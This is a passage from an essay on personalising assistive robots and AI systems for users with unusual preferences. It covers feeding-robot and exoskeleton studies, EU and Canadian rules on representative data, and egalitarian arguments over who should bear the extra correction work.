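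In Kim and colleagues' hopper experiments, the best method also depended on how many labels each user gave. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC generally beat both separate policies and a single shared policy, but for the worst-off users the shared policy did about as well as any other method, or better. With 500 labels per user, separate policies had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. If each label takes five seconds, 500 labels would take each user about 42 minutes, compared with about four minutes for 50.

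The simulated users were also easier to group than real people might be. All 30 cared about the same three qualities, disliked none of them, and had supplied training labels. Real users may care about something the encoder's summaries leave out, such as motor noise. Kim and colleagues plan to test PREC with real people and physical robots.

### Choosing the number of groups

An invented example shows the manufacturer's tradeoff in choosing K. Suppose 30 people wear an exoskeleton whose help can be set from 0 to 10. Twenty want 8, nine want 4, and one, Omar, wants 0 because he only needs steadying when he stumbles. The manufacturer estimates each person's ideal setting from their labels, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. Each group's setting is the average of its members' estimates.

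A wearer's expected squared error is then the squared distance between their ideal and the average ideal of their group, plus 4 divided by the number of people in the group. The values in the table apply if the software sorts everyone correctly.

| Groups | The 20 who want 8 | The nine who want 4 | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 42.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

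With one group, Omar gets a setting of about 6.5. With two, he joins the nine and gets about 3.6. A third group gives him his own policy, but it is based only on his labels, so his error is still 20 times that of the largest group. Thirty separate policies don't help him further, and they make everyone else's settings worse than two or three groups would. If validating a policy cost $200,000, the third group would add that much to serve one man, and 30 policies would cost $6 million. Kim and colleagues don't put a price on validation, so their results can't show the right balance between accuracy and cost.

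Omar might not get the third group anyway. The software has only noisy estimates of what people want, so the estimates for the 20 people who want 8 vary by chance. Splitting them into a higher and a lower half would reduce the total squared distance between estimates and group averages by about 47 on average, while separating Omar from the nine would reduce it by about 18. Software that chose groups only by best fit would usually split the majority into two groups that want the same thing.

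Real data show a similar limit. When Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett divided FilmTrust users into more clusters, the error fell until there were 100 clusters of about 12 people each, then began to rise. On the smaller MovieLens collection, which has far more ratings per person, the error kept falling slightly up to 200 clusters, the most they tried.

### Options for the person left over

Before a system can help Ruth or Omar, it has to detect that they don't fit. PREC can't do this, because it only compares the groups with one another. Suppose the best-fitting group's model gives each of Omar's 50 labels a probability of 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, and the only other group's model gives each a probability of 0.45. Over 50 labels, this small difference compounds, and PREC assigns a 99.5 per cent probability to Omar belonging to the best-fitting group. A manufacturer should also check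 how many of his labels that group's model predicts correctly, preferably using labels it did not train on.

Recommender systems can set a minimum similarity and put everyone below it in a separate cluster, as Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett did. *GTMedoids A New Grey Sheep Users Detection Approach* argues that this doesn't show how unusual each person is, and that other detection methods can wrongly flag people who happen to be close to a grey sheep.

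A bad fit can also mean that someone labels carelessly. Showing Omar some of the same clips twice would help check for this. If his answers match, it is worth asking him for more labels, as long as a model of his own can learn from them. Extra ratings may do little for a grey sheep whose predictions still come from a model fitted mainly to other people.

A recommender can instead use content, the features of the items themselves. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett trained a model for each grey sheep on descriptions of the films that person had rated, including genre, actors and reviews. On FilmTrust, this reduced the grey sheep's average error from 1.61 to 1.43, slightly below the 1.46 that collaborative filtering achieved for everyone else. On MovieLens, it fell from 0.79 to 0.75, again too small a change to be sure of with 18 people. Using content for every user raised the average error slightly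 on MovieLens and lowered it slightly on FilmTrust, so it makes sense to detect the grey sheep first.

Information about a recipe's content would help Ruth only if the model could represent her rule. The most accurate version in that study gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose the recipe website did the same with two features, meat and dairy. Ruth likes the chicken and the omelette but not the cheeseburger or the tofu curry, so her ratings average 3 for recipes with meat and 3 for recipes without it, and the same is true of dairy. The best-fitting weights are then zero, so the website would predict a 3 for every recipe, much as collaborative filtering did for the stew and the pie. Adding a feature for meat and dairy together, or a "kosher" tag, would solve the problem.

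The remaining option is to tune the system to each person. This is easier for a chatbot, which can adapt to each user without anyone approving the result. For an exoskeleton, a manufacturer might validate a single policy across a range of settings and let each wearer choose a setting in that range. Omar could then turn the help down to 0 himself, without belonging to a group or having his own policy. But this works only for preferences that the designers anticipated and built a control for, and only for wearers who can operate that control.

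## Assistive devices and the disabled people who use them

Omar can turn down his exoskeleton's help only if his hands can work the control. People normally correct a machine by moving or speaking, and many users of assistive devices can do little of either. A man who controls his phone with a mouth joystick can't tell a feeding robot to slow down while he is chewing. The robot's errors can also injure him, because it brings a fork to his face some 30 times in a meal.

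Needs also vary more with assistive devices than with plates or chatbots. In *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), 21 people who need help with eating described what they would want from a feeding robot. One wanted it to move as fast as possible, while another has a breathing tube in the neck and has to eat slowly. Some can lean forward for a bite, and others need the robot to put the food inside their mouths. Together they made 46 kinds of request, and one pointed out that his abilities would change as his disease progressed. Since few people share any one combination of needs, researchers have rarely had a large preference dataset to start from.

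### Preferences that researchers wrote themselves

Many researchers begin in simulation, where a robot can't hurt anyone. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, released a free simulator in which robots learn six care tasks, including feeding, dressing and bathing someone in bed. The robot earns points for doing the task and loses points for things the simulated person dislikes. Each dislike has a weight:

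| What the person dislikes | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spilled food or water | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth too fast | 1.0 |
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Force anywhere else on the body | 0.01 |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

Erickson and colleagues chose these preference weights as a baseline and used them for everyone. The software gives each simulated person a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion, but they all have the same preferences. Someone who bruises easily would presumably give force far more than a hundredth of the weight they give a spill.

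*Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator with three types of user, called neutral, cautious and impatient. The cautious user gave speed four times as much weight as the impatient one did. A program simulated each user and answered 5,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. At five seconds per answer, a real person would need about seven hours for one task.

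The researchers used these answers to adjust a robot that had learned the task but not any user's preferences. Before the adjustment, it fed the cautious user successfully in 90 per cent of trials. Ordinary fine-tuning brought its movements much closer to the user's preferences, but the success rate fell to 69 per cent. The researchers' own method matched the preferences slightly better still, and the success rate fell only to 83 per cent. Even with the better method, the robot failed more often than before, which limits the value of its gentler movements.

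Eight people then tried the method on a real robot arm. Each made 200 comparisons, but only ten came from being fed by the arm and the rest came from videos, which can't convey how a spoon feels. Participants were more satisfied with the new method than with the unadjusted robot. Ordinary fine-tuning felt more personal to them but no more satisfying, which Wang and colleagues attribute to faults such as the spoon stopping too far from the mouth. The paper gives the participants' average age, 28, but doesn't mention whether any of them were disabled. This matters because someone who can't lean forward to reach a badly placed spoon has to wait for another attempt.

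### Preferences learned from people wearing the device

Exoskeleton researchers more often ask the wearer. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, had people walk in a leg exoskeleton, say which of two gaits they preferred and suggest improvements. People find comparing gaits easier than scoring each one because walking in an exoskeleton is so unfamiliar. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the method to more gait settings by searching the possible combinations along one line at a time. In trials, people's preferences were related to how dynamic a gait was, but users also differed in what they valued.

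A quicker approach is to let wearers tune the device themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton and used a thumbstick to adjust the timing of its push and pull. They took 10.9 minutes on average, or about 1,400 steps, to find a setting they liked. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride, so one default would have suited some of them badly. Walking with the preferred setting took 16.6 per cent less energy than walking with the motors inactive, and shifting a timing by up to 8 per cent of a stride did not significantly change that saving.

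Eleven minutes is quick for a healthy adult, but someone recovering from a stroke might not manage 1,400 steps or be able to use a thumbstick. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reduce the effort by reusing a person's answers from one condition, such as a walking speed, in similar conditions. They tested this on data from nine healthy adults. Learning each condition separately would have taken an estimated eight tries per condition for an ankle exoskeleton, or six for an elbow one, to model each person's preferences about as accurately as their method did with five.

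Sharing answers across conditions worked because each person's preferences changed gradually from one condition to the next. In simulations where preferences didn't change gradually, sharing made the model less accurate than learning each condition separately. Baek and colleagues only shared answers from the same person. Sharing them between people probably carries a similar risk, and a larger one if their bodies work differently.

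The participants in the last two studies were all healthy, but prosthesis researchers need people who have lost a limb. For *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, seven people with below-knee amputations walked on a prosthetic ankle set to various angles and said each time whether they would prefer the toes higher or lower. Their answers were consistent. On level ground, when the ankle was only 1.5 degrees from a person's preferred angle, 84 per cent of answers favoured moving it towards that angle.

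The seven people also differed from one another. To walk up a ten-degree ramp, they wanted the toes an average of 7.8 degrees higher than on level ground, with a standard deviation of 4.8 degrees. If preferences follow a bell curve with that spread, an ankle set to the average would be more than 1.5 degrees from the preferred angle for about three quarters of people. The estimate is rough because some of the spread may be measurement error and people may be less sensitive to the angle on a ramp. Still, these results show that a person's preference can be steady even when people vary too much for one setting to suit everyone.

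Clinicians consider such preferences only informally when they prescribe a device. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* gives two reasons. Until recently clinicians had no rigorous, repeatable way to measure preferences, and nobody knows whether people prefer what is good for them in the long term. People may prefer an ankle because it is comfortable, or a chatbot because it flatters them, even if another would be better for them.

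### What non-disabled testers can show

Non-disabled people are easier to recruit and face less risk if a device fails, so they often do most of the testing. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), each able-bodied participant was fed 60 times. The paper's first author, also able-bodied, let the robot feed him 428 times over 22 days. The team then took the robot to the home of Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments and used it in two sessions a day. The 428 trials are good evidence that the robot could keep working for weeks. They are much weaker evidence that someone with little movement and no experience of the robot could use it, because the first author knew it well and could move out of its way.

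Few studies directly compare disabled users with their stand-ins. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to detect when a person has finished chewing. All 15 participants in the main test found its timing appropriate when they ate alone. So did both people with motor impairments who tried it later on a different robot. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if only half of such users approved, both people in a sample of two would approve one time in four.

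Non-disabled testers can also miss a benefit. *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) compared three kinds of exoskeleton gait: a standard one, a random one, and one predicted from the wearer's body measurements, age and walking speed. Unimpaired users barely noticed a difference, though a person with stiff or painful joints might have noticed more. The unimpaired users also tended to rate the last gait they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first. When preferences are collected in a single session, early choices may therefore partly reflect that the wearer wasn't used to the machine yet.

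### Six meals in two homes

Jenamani and colleagues tested their feeding robot, FEAST, with two disabled people who had helped design it and co-wrote the paper. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and very limited head and neck movement, so the robot has to place food inside his mouth. In January 2025 each had a practice meal at home and then three more meals: one alone, one while watching television and one with company.

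FEAST starts from its designers' defaults and has no dataset of other people's preferences. The user changes the defaults by speaking or typing, and a language model translates each request into changes to the robot's settings, such as its speed (low, medium or high). The software rejects changes outside the ranges the designers consider safe, and the language model then summarises the result for the user.

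Some defaults didn't suit the users' bodies. The robot treated a nod as the sign that someone had finished drinking, but Whitneck's head dipped whenever she leaned forward for a sip, so it took the cup away too soon. She asked to signal the end of a sip with a button instead. The language model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper, and she needed several more questions and requests to get what she wanted. Howe opened his mouth while talking, which would have signaled the robot to bring food, so he recorded a new signal, holding his mouth open for longer. He had to give the software a few examples of that movement and a few of other movements.

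The robot had no settings for some other requests. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken. Like the model that couldn't distinguish Ruth's white plates, the robot couldn't represent this difference. It had a single setting for how deep to dip, so she had to keep changing it between bites. At the meal with company, she set the countdown to the next bite to 100 seconds and ended up watching it instead of following the conversation. She said she would choose a much longer time in future, but a similar timer described in the paper allows no more than 100 seconds.

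By the researchers' own count, FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 kinds of request from their interviews, compared with 17 for an earlier robot with a fixed menu of settings. It picked up food on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it on 70 of 76. The researchers had to step in 18 times, including seven times in the first meal and once in the last. Most of the problems were mundane, such as a damaged marker on the mug handle and a network fault. The users also asked the researchers 20 questions, 14 of them during their first meals after the practice one.

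On a standard scale of mental workload from 0 to 100, Whitneck's average was 22 and Howe's was 7, compared with a typical score of 37. But both had worked with the team since 2022, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may find the robot more demanding. An occupational therapist new to the robot also found it easy to personalise in ten situations that the therapist made up. This tested whether the instructions were clear, but not whether someone with a spinal cord injury could follow them during a meal.

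Whitneck did not want to set up the robot from scratch each time, so she suggested describing where she was eating and having it propose suitable settings for her to refine. The robot could base those settings on her earlier meals, but for a first-time user it would have to use someone else's.

### Ten meals in one man's home

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe in more detail how much time a feeding robot takes. Five people with motor impairments and Jonathan Ko, a co-author who is paralysed from the neck down, each ate a meal using the team's robot on a university campus. The user picks a piece of food on a phone or tablet, and the robot skewers it and brings it to the user's mouth.

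| Participant | Method of control | Median time per bite | Successful pickups | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice | 2 min 26 s | 79% | D |
| 2 | Stylus | 1 min 10 s | 65% | C |
| 3 | Stylus | 1 min 0 s | 69% | F |
| 4 | Touch | 1 min 10 s | 88% | A+ |
| 5 | Touch | 1 min 15 s | 79% | B+ |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 1 min 41 s | 78% | A |

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The two slowest users controlled the robot with their mouths, so they had to stop chewing or talking to give it an instruction. Participant 1 also used a slower version of the robot, which the team later sped up. The usability grades range from F to A+, and an average would hide that range. The man who gave the F can already partly feed himself using his own technique, and he thought the robot would help people who can't.

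Ko then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He can't sit up on consecutive days, so he ate some meals in his wheelchair and others in bed. He began every meal by checking three positions of the arm: above the plate, at rest, and in front of his face. The bed's tilt, the table's height and the laptop's position kept changing, so the previous day's settings might no longer work. He would change a position, try the movement and change it again until the arm cleared his laptop.

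The robot also had trouble detecting his face. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the detector until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light the detector was so unreliable that he didn't want the arm approaching his eyes on its own, so he steered it himself. That took many commands, until he worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. But no adjustment stopped the arm from approaching at eye level, which he disliked.

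Ko fed himself at all ten meals, and an occupational therapist judged that he had gone from depending on a caregiver to needing one only on standby. He enjoyed using the robot at dinner, including in front of the television. He had also hoped to eat while working, but he types by dictation and can't dictate while chewing, and the robot needed his attention. He said that taking three times as long was worth it to avoid the frustration of being fed badly. His caregivers had to prepare food that the robot could pick up, and he expected them to go back to feeding him if setting up the robot took too long. An assistive device can therefore burden people other than its user. The hardware also costs about $50,000.

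Pretraining on other people's meals might have spared Ko some of this work. A detector trained on more faces in more kinds of light might not have mistaken a reflection for a face. But the robot couldn't have learned from other people's meals where Ko's laptop would be that evening. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) credits the deployment with showing that long trials outside the laboratory can increase users' independence and control. The trials also show that much of the adapting is to the room, which would still be necessary even with a perfect model of the user's tastes.

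### Making the teaching easier

Teaching a robot by comparing its movements can be unpleasant. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, studied robots that ask people to rank several movements they have been shown. One common method chooses the movements whose ranking would teach the robot the most. These are easy to tell apart, but they don't improve as the robot learns, so the user keeps watching movements they have already shown they dislike. Another method chooses movements increasingly close to those the user ranks highly, but they soon look too similar to rank.

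Dennler and colleagues combined the two. Their method generates movements close to the user's current favourites, then picks the ones that differ most from one another. They compared it with the older methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four movements 30 times. The table gives two scores averaged over the session, for movements described by 8 or 32 features. Both scores run from −1 to 1, where higher is better.

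| Method | Accuracy of learned preferences, 8 / 32 features | Quality of movements shown, 8 / 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0.85 / 0.37 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Step by step | 0.83 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.45 |
| Combined | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |

With 8 features, all three methods learned about equally well, but users of the most informative method saw movements that were, on average, no better at the end than at the start. Measuring only the accuracy of the result would not have shown this. With a feeding robot, bad movements are part of the burden on the user, because each one is a spoon arriving too fast or in the wrong place.

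Dennler and colleagues also had real people rank different ways a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and different ways a small social robot expressed happiness, sadness or anger. Users found the combined method more intuitive and easier to use than the older ones. This finding covers how much effort the teaching seemed to take, but not how long it takes. Each handover lasted nine seconds, so watching four handovers in each of 30 rounds would take 18 minutes, plus the time to rank them.

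### Why a proportional sample doesn't protect outliers

Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, argues that better samples will not solve this problem, because many disabled people are statistical outliers. In a 2018 essay, she describes testing models meant to guide self-driving vehicles through intersections. A friend of hers moves her wheelchair by pushing backwards with her feet, and all the models would have driven into her. The developers said the models hadn't yet been trained on enough data about people in wheelchairs. After more training, the models produced the same result with greater confidence. Treviranus guessed that they had learned how wheelchairs usually move and predicted that her friend would go the other way. This is an anecdote, not a controlled test, but it illustrates how more data about a group can make a system worse for an unusual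 member of it.

Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher then at IBM, argued the same year that disability differs from age, gender and race because it takes so many forms and people adapt to it in so many ways. Many people also keep a disability private for fear of discrimination, so a developer may not know whether a dataset includes them.

The arithmetic supports both of them. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,500 people, the size of PRISM, has a 14 per cent chance of including anyone who has it. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample would need about 30,000 people, and it would still probably include only a few with the condition. Giving all disabled people's answers more weight would not help much either. Like grey sheep, they may have little in common except being unusual, and Whitneck and Howe needed different signals even to control the same robot.

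Researchers can recruit people with particular disabilities directly, as the prosthetic ankle study did. This covers them far better than a random sample of the same size, and it is the only way to find out whether results from non-disabled testers apply to them. But if a condition is rare, the same few people will get every request to take part, so they do the work of training devices they don't yet own. People with the same diagnosis can also want different things.

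Another response is to make devices adjustable. *Questionnaire results of user experiences with wearable exoskeletons* found that users of ReWalk, an exoskeleton for walking, varied considerably in the kind of sensory feedback they wanted. It recommends letting each person try several kinds over a few training sessions and choose one. But in *Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons*, only 13 per cent of patients called adjustability important, while 74 per cent rated effectiveness at one of the top two levels of importance. Patients may have taken it for granted that a device would fit them, but the result is still a reason to improve the default settings as well as the choice of settings.

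The last reply is to let users take over when the software fails. This rescued several of Ko's meals, and it works even for preferences that no designer anticipated, as long as the machine can physically carry them out. But taking over requires attention and effort, and Ko didn't want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he asked them to automate it. The three replies work best together. Targeted data can make the robot competent around unusual bodies, and adjustments and direct control can handle what the data can't predict.

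### What the rules ask

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test a high-risk AI system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. For a feeding robot, these are people who need help with eating, so a sample matched to the general public would be unsuitable. The article doesn't mention preferences, but a preference dataset used to train part of a high-risk system is still training data. The article doesn't require developers to include every kind of user, and "sufficiently" leaves room for argument about whether they must include someone like Treviranus's friend.

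Article 10 probably covers some assistive devices used at home but not others. AI in a medical product is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale, which is probably the case for many medical exoskeletons. Manufacturers of simpler aids can often assess their own products, so a feeding robot might fall outside the rule, and a robot that only puts plates away probably would. Under amendments in force since July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

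Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI, CAN-ASC-6.2, calls for disabled people to take part throughout the life of an AI system and for developers to measure accuracy separately for them. Separate measurement would reveal a system that works well only on average, although a single figure for all disabled people could still hide a device that works for Whitneck but not for Howe. The standard covers AI systems in general, so it can apply to one trained on preference data. But it is voluntary unless the government makes it a regulation, and the law behind it, the Accessible Canada Act, mainly covers federal bodies and federally regulated industries such as banks and airlines. A private company selling feeding robots for the home would not normally have to follow it.

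## Whether the unequal burden is fair

Article 10 of the AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data but doesn't specify what representation is for. Unless that is clear, it is hard to tell whether a developer who leaves people like Ruth out of a dataset has wronged them or they are just unlucky.

### What representation is for

Suppose a robot's developer hires 1,000 people to judge pictures of cupboards, and none of them keeps kosher. Coyne describes three jobs that annotators can do, and whether the omission is a mistake depends on which one these annotators are doing.

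Choosing unrepresentative annotators isn't a mistake if their job is to extend the designers' own judgement. Coyne calls the demand for representation misplaced in that case, because the developer should want annotators who think like the designers. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Ruth could still object to a robot built this way, but her complaint would be against the designers, for selling the public a machine based on their own idea of a tidy cupboard.

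Annotators who supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an arrangement could harm someone, need to be varied but don't need to match the population's proportions. Coyne appeals to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. A single annotator who keeps kosher could explain what goes wrong when a dairy plate ends up in the meat cupboard. If annotators instead supply evidence of what the population wants, proportions matter, and this pool gives a figure of zero where the true figure might be 2 per cent. Coyne thinks such an omission also wrongs the group, much as its absence from politics or art would.

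Coyne calls annotators with authority to decide for everyone a "mini-legislature". Their only claim to that authority is that they are a random, representative sample, so a skewed pool has no claim to it, even if it decides well. A company that advertises a public panel but removes members who disagree with it would keep control while appearing to share responsibility. Coyne also notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Ruth can't expect that, because her robot applies the same majority verdict about the same plates every evening.

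Coyne would vary the annotators' role with the question. Designers can reasonably settle a chatbot's tone themselves, but should seek binding public input on political controversies. For household habits, annotators supply evidence, but even an accurate finding that 2 per cent of households keep two sets wouldn't settle how much trouble those households should have to take. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about combining different groups' preferences. Matching population shares, protecting minorities and helping the worst-off group can each justify different weights. Even giving every viewpoint equal weight involves a choice, because splitting one viewpoint into two increases its influence.

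### Three ways to share the corrections

Suppose 100 people buy the same robot, 95 with typical habits and five with unusual ones. The table gives invented figures for how many corrections each person makes before the robot fits them. In the last row, the developer replaces some typical annotators with people who have unusual habits, which makes the robot slightly worse for the 95 typical buyers. The last column squares each person's number of corrections and adds up the results, so that heavy burdens count for more.

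| | Each typical user | Each unusual user | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 2 | 14 | 260 | 1,360 |
| Extra data from unusual users | 3 | 6 | 315 | 1,035 |

Utilitarians add up benefits and harms across everyone affected, as Henry Sidgwick did in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If every correction is equally unpleasant, they should choose ordinary pretraining, because the extra data would reduce the five unusual users' corrections by 40 in total but increase the typical users' corrections by 95.

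John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. MaxMin-RLHF applies a similar idea to satisfaction. Applied to corrections, the principle means making the largest individual burden as small as possible. The extra data does that, since no one then has to make more than six corrections. But by the same rule, no pretraining is better than ordinary pretraining. Without the extra data, 95 people would therefore have to make 760 more corrections to save five people 20. Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over their whole lives, so anyone who applies it to a household robot has to defend that step separately.

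Derek Parfit described a less extreme view in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but large enough benefits to better-off people can still outweigh it. One simple version squares each person's number of corrections, though Parfit did not propose this. Reducing one person's corrections from 14 to six lowers the square by 160, while raising another's from two to three adds five. Across the two groups, the total decrease is 800 and the total increase is 475, so this version favors the extra data.

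This result depends on how common the unusual users are. With more than 160 typical users for every five unusual ones, the sum of squares favours ordinary pretraining again. Ruth, whose habit only 2 per cent of households shared in the earlier example, would be left with her 14 corrections. A rule based only on the largest burden would still favour the extra data if there were a million typical users, which may seem excessive. T. M. Scanlon defended a related way of reasoning in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), comparing individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up. Here, an unusual user can object to eight more corrections under ordinary pretraining, while a typical user can object to only one more under the alternative.

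One could also argue that nobody should have to make more than a tolerable number of corrections. This is analogous to Harry Frankfurt's argument in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally that everyone has enough money, not that everyone has the same amount. If the limit is eight corrections, only the extra data is acceptable. A limit of 12 would also allow skipping pretraining, a limit of 14 would allow every option in the table, and a limit of five would allow none. A developer would need a reason for choosing a particular limit, such as the point at which many people give up or become too tired to continue.

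All of these comparisons assume that a correction takes everyone the same effort. Jonathan Ko, who controlled his feeding robot with a mouth joystick, would probably find a correction far more tiring than Ruth would. If each correction took an unusual user three times as much effort, the totals for ordinary pretraining and extra data would become 400 and 375. Even a utilitarian would then choose the extra data, and would do so at anything above about 2.4 times the effort. For many disabled users, the choice may therefore not depend on which of these theories is right.

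### Whether it would be fairer not to pretrain

If ordinary pretraining creates the inequality, the developer could remove it by selling everyone a blank robot. The best-known argument against this kind of equality is the levelling-down objection, which Parfit gave in the same lecture. He argued that anyone who thinks equality is good in itself must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, although it would help nobody. Larry Temkin accepted this in *Inequality* (1993). He thought a change could be better in one respect without being better for anyone, but he also valued things other than equality and didn't recommend levelling down overall.

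The blank robot levels everyone down compared with a robot trained on the extra data, because typical users make seven more corrections and unusual users four more. This isn't true when it is compared with ordinary pretraining, since the five unusual users each make four fewer corrections. They object to ordinary pretraining because other people's habits have made their own robots harder to teach, not because they envy their neighbours.

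The objection is therefore decisive only when pretraining also helps unusual users, or at least doesn't hurt them, and that depends on the design. In the earlier calculations, pretraining doubled Ruth's work when the robot had to unlearn a habit for each dish, but it saved a rare user most of her work when the robot could recognise her type.

A reset button that erases the pretrained habits might be better than withholding pretraining from everyone. If the five unusual users pressed it on the first day, they would make ten corrections each and the typical users would still make two. The total would be 240 and the sum of squares 880, both lower than with the extra data. Rawls's principle and a ceiling of eight corrections would still favour the extra data, because the largest burden would be ten with the button and six with the data. Users would also need to know from the start that they were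 unusual, because the button would not reduce Ruth's total if she made four corrections before pressing it and ten afterwards.

### Expensive tastes and needs

Someone might reply that people with unusual preferences should bear the extra burden of satisfying them. Ronald Dworkin defended a version of this view in *What Is Equality? Part 1: Equality of Welfare* (1981). He imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thought Louis had no claim to more than an equal share of resources. Similarly, a man who wants his mugs in the order he bought them can perhaps be expected to teach the robot that order himself.

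Dworkin recognized that disabilities differ from tastes. In *Part 2: Equality of Resources*, published the same year, he counted physical and mental impairments among a person's circumstances, for which others may owe compensation. He proposed setting the amount of compensation by asking how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability.

One person can make both kinds of request during a single meal. Aimee Whitneck needed a button because of how her body moves when she drinks, but she wanted more dressing on some foods as a matter of taste. The developer has more reason to spend money on the button, though a log of requests would record each as one change to the settings.

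Ruth is harder to place. Dworkin's line puts her religion with tastes, because it is part of her idea of a good life and not an obstacle to it. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen instead drew the line between disadvantages that come from a person's choices and those that come from bad luck. He thought people could deserve compensation for expensive tastes that they couldn't help forming or couldn't now lose. By that test, a woman who grew up in a kosher home might have a stronger claim than a convert, but a robot company is not well placed to ask whether Ruth converted.

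But Ruth has a better reply, which doesn't depend on her upbringing. Louis's tastes are expensive because the things he likes are scarce. Keeping dairy plates in their own cupboard uses no more of the robot's time than stacking them by size. Ruth has to teach the robot to do it only because the developer pretrained it on the preferences of people who arrange their cupboards differently. If most of the annotators had kept kosher, her neighbour would have had to do the teaching. In *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), Cohen similarly argued that the bad luck can lie in what a taste costs rather than in having it.

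Dworkin could answer that the price of anything depends on what other people want, and that this is fair if everyone starts with equal means. That doesn't excuse dataset makers who recruited whoever was convenient, since nobody gave Ruth an equal chance to influence the dataset. The argument is stronger against having to include a preference that would be rare in any sample. If a developer spends $10,000 teaching a system a habit, that comes to 10 cents per person if 100,000 users share the habit and $1,000 if ten do. Ruth's claim to be included is therefore strong, because many households keep kosher. A man who arranges his mugs by a private system has a weaker claim and would have to rely on a good reset button.

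### Paying for the difference

Ordinary pretraining saves typical users so much work that they could help everyone else and still benefit. In the example, typical users make 760 fewer corrections than they would with a blank robot, while unusual users make 20 more. Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test in *Welfare Propositions of Economics and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1939) under which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually compensate the losers was a political question.

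If avoiding a correction is worth 50 cents to a user, paying each unusual user $4 would compensate them for the eight corrections that the extra data would have saved them. This would cost each typical user 21 cents, which is less than the 50 cents' worth of effort that the extra data would require of them. Paying unusual users therefore looks better than changing the dataset, provided that someone actually pays them.

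Even then, money is a poor remedy for some of the burden. Paying someone doesn't undo the robot's use of a dairy plate for a roast, and few people would accept 50 cents to have a robot move a fork toward their eyes. The company would also have to decide whom to pay. If it paid for each correction, people would have a reason to make unnecessary ones, and anyone who had given up correcting the robot would get nothing. If it paid by group, Ruth would have to prove her religion to the company.

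Help with teaching the robot avoids some of these problems. A technician could visit during the first week, since users may need the most help early on, as they did in the home trials of FEAST. The company could offer this help to every buyer, so no one would have to reveal a religion or diagnosis to get it.

The savings could also pay for a larger dataset. The typical users in the example lose out only because the new data replaces data about people like them. If the developer added the new annotators and kept the old ones, typical users might still make two corrections and unusual users six. The total would fall to 220, the lowest so far, and the sum of squares to 560, while the largest burden would stay at six. Some of the apparent conflict between fairness and efficiency therefore comes from the developer's limited budget. A larger dataset wouldn't remove the conflict entirely, because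 a single reward model still gives a response the same score for every user.

### Preferences a system should refuse

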